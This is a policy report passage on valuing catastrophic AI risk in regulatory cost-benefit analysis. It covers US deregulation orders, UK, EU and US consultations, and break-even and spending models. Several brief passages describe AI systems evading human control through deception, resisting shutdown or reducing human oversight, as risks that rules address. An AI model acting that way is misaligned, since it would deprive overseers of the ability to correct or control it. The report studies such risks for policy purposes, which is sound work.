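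In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) thinks the bigger problem is procedural, because neither the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) nor the courts usually ask whether an agency should have worked on something else. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore stop a bad rule, but it is rarely applied to a decision to do nothing. Livermore thinks governments are more likely to make a catastrophe worse by doing nothing than by issuing a bad rule.

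Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks to find measures whose benefits justify their costs, including research funding and new laws. There is a precedent under President George W. Bush, when OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to act on some risks they had neglected. Livermore describes the office as already badly overstretched, so it would need more staff.

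The record on AI fits Livermore's account better than one based on discount rates. A better circular could have improved the analysis of a rule on loss of control, but no agency was drafting such a rule that required the full analysis. A review would still lack the necessary probabilities, but it would at least require officials to write down what they didn't know.

The Institute for Law & AI, known as LawAI, which published both of those papers, responded to the 2023 draft with changes of its own:

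- Agencies should analyse effects over a minimum period, so that they could not leave out the distant future by choosing a short one.
- The "important" and "likely" effects that agencies must consider should include catastrophes, even very improbable ones.
- Agencies should get fuller instructions on comparing models and on harms that nobody can reverse.
- Future generations should count as a group when agencies examine who gains and who loses.
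- A rule that might affect catastrophic risk should get the full review even if it is cheap.
- The discount rate should fall to zero in a narrow set of cases involving irreversible harm.

Changing which rules get reviewed would probably matter most for AI, because safety rules for a handful of developers may cost little. But the added analysis would also delay low-cost protective rules, a drawback LawAI does not discuss.

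A zero discount rate is harder to defend, because a permanent loss of even $1 million a year would add up to an infinite sum, and almost any cost would be worth paying to avoid it. LawAI argues that discounting assumes people can invest a resource and have more of it later, which is not true of an extinct species. That is a fair reason to treat some losses differently, but an agency would still need a way to stop one such loss from outweighing everything else.

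LawAI also praises the British discount rate for its attention to catastrophe. As Cordes sets it out, the British rate is:

1.5% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The 2.0% is expected economic growth, and the 1.0 reflects how much less an extra pound is worth to richer people. The 1.5% is a preference for earlier benefits, and part of it represents the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a policy's returns. That part raises the discount rate, so officials count later benefits less when they think a catastrophe is more likely. They also treat the probability of catastrophe as fixed, although a safety rule would aim to reduce it.

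### Ten old rules for each new one

The order that ended the 2023 circular was mainly about costs. In Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump described federal regulation as "a substantial restraint on our economic growth and ability to build and innovate". An agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits it. For the 2025 fiscal year, the savings from each agency's repealed rules had to significantly exceed the costs of its new ones. From 2026, the budget office sets each agency an annual cost limit.

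Under *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), costs and savings from repealed rules count towards the limit, but benefits do not.

Suppose an AI testing rule costs developers $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit is $100 million a year, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $80 million. The cap, however, counts only the rule's cost. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* treats rules as permanent and uses a 7% discount rate, which makes the present value of that cost about $286 million. The agency would have to find savings of that size elsewhere, just as it would for a rule that cost the same and prevented nothing.

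If the agency later repealed the testing rule, it would also get credit for the saved costs, with nothing subtracted for the increased risk of disaster. Clark also tells agencies that when they lift a restriction, the savings should generally include the full value, to both buyers and sellers, of the activity it had prevented. An agency can therefore count lost innovation when it repeals a rule, even though it couldn't count an avoided catastrophe when it adopted the rule.

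Executive Order 12866 remains in force, so agencies must still weigh benefits when they decide on a rule. In principle, an agency can't repeal the testing rule merely to earn the credit. It must find that the benefits of the repeal justify its costs, and a court may ask it to explain its decision. The danger is that an agency with a fixed limit would choose a cheap rule over a better but more expensive one, or never begin the better one.

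The exemptions could cover some AI rules. A national security rule qualifies if the cost-benefit analysis shows that security is its primary direct benefit and OIRA agrees that following the normal procedure would be impracticable or against the public interest. Binding rules must meet a stricter test, which requires the agency to have good cause to skip public comment. A rule against AI-designed weapons would easily fit the national security exemption. A rule against losing control of a commercial system might also fit, but the agency would have to argue for it. Agencies that issue emergency rules usually still have to find ten rules to repeal, but they get more time to do so.

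The ratio is also looser in practice than it sounds. CEI's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) reports 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 significant regulatory ones, about two to one. Smaller repeals count towards the ten, and agencies can save extra repeals for later years. CEI favors deregulation, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many new rules agencies issued.

### What actual AI measures counted

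In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and on very large computing clusters. The reports would include the results of safety tests. The Bureau estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $500,000, or 0.5% of the $100 million threshold.

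The Bureau described the benefit in words, as information the government needed for national defense. The proposal included loss of control, since it covered models that could evade human control through deception. But nobody estimated how the reports would change the probability of that happening, and it's hard to see how anyone could have, since a report makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and the department appears never to have finalized the proposal.

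California's privacy regulator produced much larger numbers in 2024, when it assessed a package of rules on automated decisions, privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. State agencies must write a detailed economic assessment when a regulation's effects exceed $50 million in a year. The regulator estimated that the package would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year and bring benefits of about $1.5 billion that year, rising to about $66 billion in 2036. All of the estimated benefits came from reduced cybercrime.

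The rules on automated decisions, such as those about hiring and loans, contributed nothing to that benefit. Fairer decisions and more control over personal data were described but not quantified. This is good evidence for the view that recorded harms get counted, since cybercrime victims report their losses in dollars. We can learn little from it about catastrophe, which the rules did not address. The regulator narrowed the rules after businesses objected to the cost.

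California's legislators went further in addressing catastrophic risk, with much less analysis. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and to be able to shut a model down. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control.

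The fiscal analyses of both bills dealt with the state's own spending, such as staff for new duties, enforcement by the attorney general and plans for a public computing cluster. They were not meant to compare costs to developers with benefits to the public, and they put no value on avoiding a catastrophe. The $500 million and $1 billion figures are legal thresholds that determine which disasters the bills cover. They are not estimates of how likely a disaster is or how much it is worth spending to prevent one.

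### Which 2026 measures would need an analysis

The White House accord of September 2026 would not need a cost-benefit analysis, because its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. If an agency later turned those standards into a binding rule, it would have to assess their costs and benefits. Clark's guidance also applies the ten-for-one order to significant guidance documents that impose costs, even if they are not formally rules.

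Congress can pass a law without any cost-benefit analysis. The Congressional Budget Office estimates how a bill would affect the federal budget and whether it would impose large costs on business, but it does not normally put a dollar value on the harm the bill would prevent. Executive Order 12866 applies only when an agency later writes rules to carry out the law.

Three proposals before Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so any cost-benefit analysis would probably concern the rules on how evaluations work. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator might have to analyze the costs and benefits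 of its general rules for granting approval, but probably not of each decision about a single model.

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have no old rules of its own to repeal, but it could meet the ten-for-one order with repeals from elsewhere in the department, because Clark treats a cabinet department as one agency. If Congress set an explicit deadline for a rule, the department could issue it on time and find the repeals later.

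The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, includes measures that would be treated very differently under cost-benefit rules. It would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions, and courts could enforce that liability without any agency estimating its effects. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A general rule setting such a limit would almost certainly exceed the $100 million threshold, so officials would have to compare the value of delayed products with a reduction in risk that no federal agency has yet tried to estimate.

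## What consultation records show

Officials might leave a risk out of an assessment because nobody told them about it. Readers can check this explanation against consultation records, since governments publish their questions and at least a summary of the answers. In Britain, people did raise existential risk with the officials who had left it out of their totals. The European and American records are harder to interpret, because analysts sorted thousands of submissions into categories that mostly didn't separate loss of control from other worries.

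### Sixty-four replies to the British assessment

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on its 2023 white paper for 12 weeks, until 21 June. It received 409 written submissions and analysed 359 of them after removing blanks, spam and duplicates. Most came from businesses, trade associations and trade unions. The department asked 33 questions about the policy. It asked another eight about the impact assessment and received 64 written responses to those.

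| What the department asked about the assessment | How people answered |
|---|---|
| Does the case for acting cover current and future harms? | More than half disagreed |
| Does trust drive demand for AI? | Over half agreed, about a quarter disagreed |
| Is there more evidence on how many firms are affected and what they would pay? | Mixed |
| Are the cost estimates for the central team right? | A slight majority somewhat disagreed |
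| Are there other ways to measure the policy's success? | More than a third suggested some |
| Would closer scrutiny prohibit some AI systems? | Over half said yes |
| Did officials score the options correctly? | Just over a third agreed, and about as many disagreed |
| Is there other evidence for or against the analysis? | Almost half of the written answers said it underestimated AI's impacts |

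On the first question, nearly half of respondents said the assessment did not deal adequately with every risk. "Many" of these critics said it failed to account for unexpected harms or for existential and systemic risks. The department uses "some" for a tenth to a fifth of respondents, and "many" for a large number, up to half. If all 64 answered the question, nearly half would be about 30 people, and "many" of those could be about 7 to 15. The summary also counts the three kinds of risk together, so a person worried about a market crash may be grouped with one worried about extinction.

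Even seven people making the criticism would be enough to show that officials had heard it. They already knew about the risk, since their assessment describes a system that resists being turned off. So ignorance does not explain why they left this risk out of the totals.

The department summarised the criticisms of the assessment in an annex but did not answer them there. Elsewhere in its response, published in February 2024, it discussed loss of control under the name "autonomy risks". It wrote that some experts expect future AI agents to be able to actively reduce human control and increase their own influence. It said the likelihood of this is debated, but that the new AI Safety Institute would test powerful systems for hazardous capabilities.

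The response also made a case for binding rules on the few companies that develop "highly capable general-purpose" systems, models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the time. The department acknowledged that its sector-by-sector approach might miss significant risks from these systems. It suggested choosing which developers to regulate by the computing power used to train a model and by tests of what the model can do. The developers' duties might include risk management, transparency and new rules on how they govern themselves.

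But it would legislate only if existing safeguards were inadequate, voluntary measures unreliable and current legal powers insufficient. Ministers would also have to be confident that the new rules would significantly reduce risk "without unduly dampening innovation and competition". This last condition involves a tradeoff between safety and innovation, and the department did not say how it would measure either.

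The consultation may have had little to do with the government's interest in loss of control. The department said it was exploring rules for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) because respondents had repeatedly called for them. But respondents also had more ordinary reasons for wanting such rules, such as uncertainty about who is legally responsible when a model causes harm. When the department asked an open question about gaps in its policy, only "a few" people mentioned existential risk. The more likely explanations for the government's interest are the international AI safety summit it hosted and the institute it set up between the end of the consultation and the response.

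### How questions steered the answers

The question about trust concerned extra profit for AI companies, the only benefit that officials had valued in money. Respondents who agreed that trust drives demand were therefore supporting that part of the calculation. Some who disagreed thought companies buy AI to raise productivity, or out of "fear of missing out". They often added that pursuing higher demand detracts from protecting the public.

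The department did not ask what it would be worth to prevent harm. Under its third question, it invited evidence on four estimates and assumptions:

- the number of businesses affected, with 3,170 producing AI and 431,671 using it
- whether firms that use AI would face lower costs than firms that make it
- the cost of learning the new rules, from £2.7 million to £33.7 million
- the cost of complying with them, from £107 million to £6.7 billion

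Someone with a figure for the cost of AI accidents could have submitted it under the last question, which asked for any other evidence. But people tend to answer the specific questions they are asked, and the department had given them estimates of business costs to correct and no estimate of harm.

The question about prohibited systems had a similar slant. In the assessment, officials had counted products that regulators might stop as lost profit for businesses. But a third of the people who explained their answers said that some AI systems threaten society and should be prohibited, and some thought that a policy that prohibited nothing would have failed.

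Wording may also explain an apparent contradiction. In the main consultation, the department asked whether its principles would cover the risks of AI "when implemented effectively", and a majority agreed. When it asked whether the assessment covered current and future harms, more than half disagreed. The answers might have differed anyway, because different people responded and one question was about principles while the other was about evidence. Still, people answering the first question had to assume that the policy would work, and many of those who disagreed were worried that it would not, citing weak enforcement and unprepared regulators.

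The headings analysts use to sort answers after a consultation closes can have a similar effect. In 2020 the European Commission consulted on its AI white paper, which proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk systems. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues analysed 6,667 answers to 18 open questions, along with 408 position papers, in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They took up to three main arguments from each position paper and searched all of the papers for four topics they had chosen in advance: the definition of AI, the costs of regulation, the institutions that would oversee it, and the requirements for high-risk systems.

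The researchers gave costs their own heading, although as many as 344 of the 408 papers did not explicitly mention them. Businesses and their associations made 42 of the 75 mentions the researchers found. The heading made sense because the researchers also had to estimate what the law would cost. They had no matching heading for the value of the harm the law would prevent, though they reviewed published research on harm elsewhere in the study.

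The list of main arguments includes only seven papers under human oversight, but the researchers found 109 that mentioned it when they searched for views on each proposed requirement. Both numbers can be correct, since a paper can mention a subject without making it a main argument, and the list left out arguments that belonged under the four chosen topics. A risk nobody searched for could therefore have come up in dozens of papers and barely appeared in the results.

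Loss of control does not appear in Renda and colleagues' summary of the position papers. At least 74 papers said that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed work, at least 42 stressed fundamental rights, and 21 raised discrimination and bias. Several respondents came closest to raising catastrophic risk when they suggested that officials consider risks to society as a whole, such as damage to democracy or the environment. This is fair evidence that loss of control was not a leading concern in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, but it can't show that nobody raised it, because there was a limit of three arguments per paper.

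The Commission acted on some of the feedback. It responded to complaints about the definition by listing high-risk uses. It did not adopt a voluntary label for other AI systems, an idea that had drawn doubts in at least 21 papers and support in at least eight.

### What Europe asked in 2025

The European Commission consulted several times before proposing its digital omnibus, the package that delayed and lightened parts of the AI Act. Three consultations in the spring of 2025, on AI, cybersecurity and data, drew 718 responses in total, and each included questions on simplifying the rules. A call for evidence in the autumn drew another 512. Business associations and companies sent about 320 of those (63%), non-governmental organisations about 48, and universities and research institutes about 20.

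Most businesses that discussed the high-risk rules wanted more time to comply, with suggestions ranging from 6 to 24 months. Almost all of the non-governmental organisations objected to a delay, as did some citizens and some of the bodies that write technical standards, but the Commission proposed one. Many small firms asked for guidance, subsidised checks and simpler procedures, but did not necessarily want the law changed.

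It also surveyed 106 small and medium-sized firms, asking which parts of the AI Act they found difficult and what help would reduce the burden. A third of the firms chose templates and toolkits. In September it held an online "reality check" on the Act with ten participants from business and two civil society organisations. The agenda covered how companies were preparing for the high-risk and transparency rules, their experience of the rules already in force, and how much staff time and money they were spending. The agenda did not include the harm that the rules might prevent.

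The participants gave the Commission the kind of figures it had asked for. One company reported having ten people working on compliance, and another reported about 20. A business association put the cost of compliance at €100,000 per high-risk project, about seven times the highest figure in the Commission's 2021 assessment, which included an outside check. The true cost may have been higher than officials expected, but the association had an interest in reporting a high number. Two civil society groups could hardly have produced a comparable figure for prevented harm in the same two and a half hours, even if asked.

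One request in the call for evidence did concern the most advanced models. Several large businesses and associations, especially from outside Europe, wanted the Commission to revise the threshold above which a model counts as having systemic risk. Developers of models above it must assess dangers that include loss of control. The amendments listed in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national governments, did not include this change. They would have given the EU's AI Office more power over products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, partly because of the development of AI agents. The Commission asked mainly about burdens and adopted much of what businesses wanted, but it did not weaken the rules most relevant to loss of control.

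### Ten thousand comments on the American plan

On 6 February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. President Trump had already ordered officials to write the plan within 180 days, with the aim of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. Anyone who wanted slower development therefore had to argue against the plan's purpose. The White House later published the 10,068 comments it had received by the 15 March deadline.

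For the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of these comments closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. The model gave each comment a main and a secondary label from a list of six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist", "National Security Hawk" and "Public Interest AI". The label closest to this report's subject was "Safety Advocate", for people who put most weight on long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

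The researchers found that technology companies, with the notable exception of Anthropic, rarely argued for safety. Industry mostly wanted American leadership and little regulation, though large software firms were more likely than the leading AI laboratories to emphasise responsible development. Civil society, including universities and advocacy groups, was more concerned with trust, safety, civil liberties and copyright, and generally open to rules that reduce risk.

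The findings on industry are fairly reliable, because the researchers themselves read submissions from all 16 companies they classed as Big Tech. The computer classification needs more caution. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 99% of organisation types but only about 85% of worldviews, and even where they agreed, both could have been wrong. The instructions to the model also listed "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and national security hawks, and put "human oversight" under a third label, "Responsible AI Advocate". The model could plausibly have put a comment about keeping AI under human control in any of the three groups.

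Errors like these matter most when a group is small. The researchers discarded 485 comments they considered to have no useful policy content, which left 9,583. Suppose 3% of those, about 290, came from safety advocates. If the model labelled all of them correctly but also gave the label to 3% of everyone else, it would add about 280 more and nearly double the group's apparent size. Discarding comments could instead make the group look smaller. One discarded comment said that AI "has no place in the future of America", which is not a policy proposal but might well come from someone who fears the technology.

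IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compared the White House's final plan with the comments of 755 organisations. It identified three common requests that the White House granted: AI education and training, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. The plan included no action on three other common concerns: copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. The White House also gave high priority to some subjects that few organisations had raised, such as "woke AI".

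The two analyses measured different things. Carvão and colleagues sorted commenters by outlook, so a national security hawk who wrote a page about loss of control might still count as a hawk. IAPP looked for common themes, which would miss a risk that only 20 organisations discussed, however well they discussed it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, compiled recommendations from the comments into a searchable database. This is more useful for finding what officials could have done about a particular risk, but it shows little about how many people shared the concern.

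According to IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about AI companies infringing copyright. This harm is already happening and courts can put a price on it, but the White House's final plan did not mention copyright. The plan did support research into how AI systems work so that people can control them better, and more testing of their performance and reliability. IAPP calls these only slight nods towards safeguards, but they include work relevant to loss of control, which industry had rarely asked for. This does not fit the idea that governments act on near-term harms because those are the ones they hear about.

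### Who answers, and what they bring

People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the results can't be read like an opinion poll. The American comments came from more than 9,000 individuals, nearly all of whom raised copyright. They are not a cross-section of the public, although Carvão and colleagues call the comments a representative snapshot of the country's opinions on AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned that its sample might not reflect public opinion. The largest group in that sample by sector was the AI, digital and technology industry, which had the staff to answer 33 questions and a financial reason to do so.

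Organised campaigns can distort the numbers further. Several British creative organisations sent identical or very similar responses about copyright, and the department counted each one like any other response. If everyone had answered the same question, 36 copies of one letter would have been enough to move a subject from "a few" respondents to "some". The signatories may have been sincere, but the count would mostly reflect how well they had organised. A campaign about extinction could inflate the measured level of concern in the same way.

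However, one submission with good evidence can be more useful to an analyst than a thousand without it. A lack of evidence may be the greater weakness of the British responses on catastrophe. Almost half of the written answers to the last question said that AI's impacts were much larger and more harmful than the assessment implied, but the department's summary does not report that any of them estimated how much larger. Some respondents thought AI's future was too uncertain for any estimate to be accurate. Respondents therefore apparently gave officials no way to put a value on the harms they said were missing.

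## Putting a value on a rare catastrophe

The people who told British officials that their assessment understated AI's harms apparently sent no figure that would have helped. For deaths, at least, officials had one already. British analysts routinely put a money value on preventing a death when they assess a road scheme, and the same value can go into a calculation about a disaster:

expected benefit = reduction in probability × deaths averted × value of a prevented fatality + other losses avoided

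Analysts multiply the losses an accident would cause, including deaths, injuries, ruined property and lost output, by the amount a rule reduces its probability. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people from 3% to 2%. On average it prevents 100 deaths, worth £200 million at £2 million each. If the accident would also destroy £5 billion of property, the rule saves another £50 million, so it is worth adopting if it costs less than £250 million. Analysts can use this method even if such an accident has never happened, but somebody has to estimate its probability with and without the rule.

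### Where the value of a death comes from

The value of a prevented fatality is based on what people would pay to make themselves slightly safer, not on a price for any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent an average of one death.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Researchers can ask them, or they can look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main value for preventing one death was $11.8 million for 2021, in a range of about $7 million to $16.5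 million. The British road-safety value was close to £2 million in 2019 and has since risen with prices and incomes. Higher American incomes and different methods probably explain much of the gap. Departments within one government also estimate these values differently, and *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework for making their decisions consistent.

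Researchers usually ask people to value small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000, and the answers don't apply to large ones. A person who would pay £200 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not pay £1 million, the proportional amount, to avoid a one-in-two chance, if only because most people don't have that much. At the same rate, certain death would be valued at £2 million, and few people would accept that sum in exchange for their life.

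A rule against catastrophe can still meet this condition, because it may change each person's chance of dying only slightly, even if the disaster would kill everyone. But the value is the same for a million deaths in one event as for a million separate deaths, although a single event on that scale might also destroy the hospitals and public services that survivors would need. Analysts can count that damage among the other losses if they can estimate it.

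### A break-even sum for the British options

Break-even analysis turns the formula round. Officials who don't know how much a rule would reduce the probability of a disaster can calculate how much it would have to:

reduction needed = net cost ÷ (deaths × value of a prevented fatality + other losses)

The 2023 British assessment includes the necessary costs. Option 3, the central regulator, would have cost about £7.16 billion more in net terms over ten years than option 2, which officials preferred, according to totals from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

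Britain has about 68 million people. If each death is valued at an illustrative £2 million, the death of everyone in the country would be a loss of £136 trillion. Option 3's extra cost of £7.16 billion is 0.0053% of that, so the option breaks even if it lowers the ten-year chance of such a disaster by 0.0053 percentage points, or about 1 in 19,000. The reduction has to be about 1 in 190 for a disaster that kills 680,000 people, or 1% of the population, and about 1 in 19 for one that kills 68,000. Preventing a single disaster with fewer than about 3,600 deaths could not justify the extra cost on deaths alone, even if the disaster were certain without the rule and impossible with it.

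These all amount to the same requirement of about 3,600 fewer expected deaths over the decade, or 360 a year. Each resident would in effect pay about £105 to lower their chance of dying over those ten years by 1 in 19,000. That is well within the range for which researchers designed the value.

The answer depends on the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Reduction needed if everyone dies | Reduction needed if 1% die |
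|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 190 |
| Each death valued at £1 million | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 95 |
| Each death valued at £4 million | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 380 |
| A third of AI systems are high-risk, so the extra cost is £21.1 billion | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 64 |
| The disaster comes after ten years, discounted at 3.5% | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 135 |
| The disaster also destroys £600 billion of output and property | 1 in 19,100 | 1 in 270 |

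None of these changes alters the result by more than about a factor of three, whereas forecasts of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude. The price put on a life therefore matters much less here than the choice of forecast.

The calculation does not show that option 3 would achieve the reduction. The rule would have to remove about 1/190 of the risk if the chance of everyone dying over the decade is 1%, and about 1/19 if the chance is 1 in 1,000. If the chance is below 1 in 19,000, even removing all of it would not be enough.

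There are also good reasons to doubt that option 3, which could have cost billions, would have done much to reduce the risk of loss of control. It copied the EU's draft law of April 2021, which had no duties for general-purpose models. A dangerous system might also be built in California or Hangzhou, where a British regulator has no authority. And if heavy rules slowed the spread of tools that defend against dangerous AI, the added risk would have to be subtracted from any reduction.

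Option 2, which has a central monitoring team, breaks even with a far smaller reduction in risk. Compared with doing nothing, it would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 390,000, which equals about 176 fewer expected deaths over ten years.

Officials could have printed these figures beside the word "high" without estimating the probability of anything.

### Bombs on aircraft and accidents at reactors

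American counter-terrorism officials have used break-even analysis for years, because they can estimate what a security measure costs but not how often terrorists would attack without it. The Transportation Security Administration used it in its 2016 rule on full-body scanners at airports.

A 2011 analysis of the scanners by the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller shows how the method works. The scanners would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a bomb on an airliner would cause losses of $2 billion to $50 billion and that the scanners would reduce the risk by 5% to 10%. The midpoints are $26 billion and 7.5%, so for each attack that would otherwise succeed, the scanners save an average of:

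7.5% × $26 billion = $1.95 billion

It would take about 0.6 such attacks a year, or three every five years, to cover $1.2 billion a year. That number would fall to one every four years at the most favorable ends of both ranges and rise to 12 a year at the least favorable.

Readers can compare that result with history. Bombers had tried to bring down airliners bound for the United States in 2001 and 2009, and both had failed, so an attack every two years that would otherwise succeed looks like a lot. There is no comparable record for loss of control, so two people can look at the same break-even figure of 1 in 19,000 and reach opposite conclusions.

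Nuclear regulators have more data to work with. Engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which they know from experience. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, then values the harm from radiation at $5,200 per person-rem, a unit of dose added up over everyone exposed. The commission gets that figure by multiplying $9 million, the value of a statistical life, by the roughly 5.8-in-10,000 chance that one rem eventually kills the person who receives it. An accident that gave a million people one rem each would count as $5.2 billion of harm to health, before adding the cost of evacuated homes and abandoned land.

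After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the commission's staff considered requiring filters on the vents of 31 American reactors with similar designs. A filter would have cost roughly $15 million. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a meltdown each year and 25 years left to run, which makes the chance over its remaining life about 1 in 2,000. Ignoring discounting, the filter breaks even if it would avert:

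$15 million ÷ (1/2,000) = $30 billion

That figure is hard to meet for one reactor. The staff found that the costs they could quantify exceeded the benefits, but in 2012 they recommended the filters anyway, as extra protection against accidents their models might have missed. The commissioners never required them. Officials who argue for looking beyond the quantified costs and benefits can evidently lose, even in a field with decades of failure data.

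British safety law weights the comparison towards caution. The operator of a hazardous site must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and regulators have suggested that for serious risks the cost may be up to ten times the benefit. For option 3, a factor of ten would lower the required reduction from 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 190,000. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, according to Phillips-Robins.

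### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to the largest disasters, defined as those that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% in the next decade if the risk is constant. They conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

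They then propose a program for the US government that includes prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans and a world population of under 9 billion, the benefit is:

- 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 American lives
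- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The program's benefits exceed its costs by about $246 billion, even though most of the inputs are unfavorable to it. Shulman and Thornley used the lowest of the Department of Transportation's values and a 7% discount rate, and assumed that the government pays everything at the start while the benefit arrives at the end. With the department's main value, a 3% rate and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

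The result is more sensitive to another way of valuing health. American analysts often use a threshold of $50,000 for each year of healthy life a treatment adds. Shulman and Thornley think inflation and growth more than justify using $100,000, at which the program is worth about $412 billion and barely passes. At $50,000 it would fail as a package, though they believe many of the separate measures would still be worthwhile.

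The weak point is the estimate that the program would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ from ours only in the things we are unsure about, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They state the claim clearly, but it is still a judgment. On their cautious figures, the program breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about 1 in 1,600 worlds, so a reader who thinks their estimate is too optimistic by a factor of two should reject the program.

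The evidence is much better for some parts of the program than for others. Most of the money would go to defending against pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This estimate is based on how often such pandemics have happened, not on a forecast of an unprecedented event.

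AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion of the total. At the same cautious values, that spending would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Many people who doubt Ord's 10% estimate could accept that it would do that much. But the money would pay for research and policy work, so the calculation is of little use in judging a rule that stops companies from selling a product.

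### Jones's estimate of worthwhile spending on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what a country should spend on AI risk alone. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but many AI experts put the risk from advanced AI at least as high as Covid-19's death rate. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

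In the model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to make a one-time extinction less likely. The main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The lives of future generations count for nothing.

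The risk that remains is then:

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G

where G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which makes G about 1.6 and leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the starting risk is only 0.5%, the answer falls to 8.3% of GDP. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a starting risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The average was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in a third of them, usually because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it.

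These shares look too high given the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The gap probably comes from mismatched units, because Jones's model expresses spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption. If so, the baseline case would not justify any spending, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumed for any of it to be worth the cost.

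Jones's starting point still holds. If people value their lives at $10 million and face a 1% risk of dying, a measure that halved that risk would be worth $50,000 to each of them, or about 6% of GDP a year for a decade. Whether a government should spend anything like that depends on whether such a measure exists. Nobody has good data on how much each extra billion dollars of spending reduces the risk, and the conclusion depends on that figure at least as much as on the probability of disaster.

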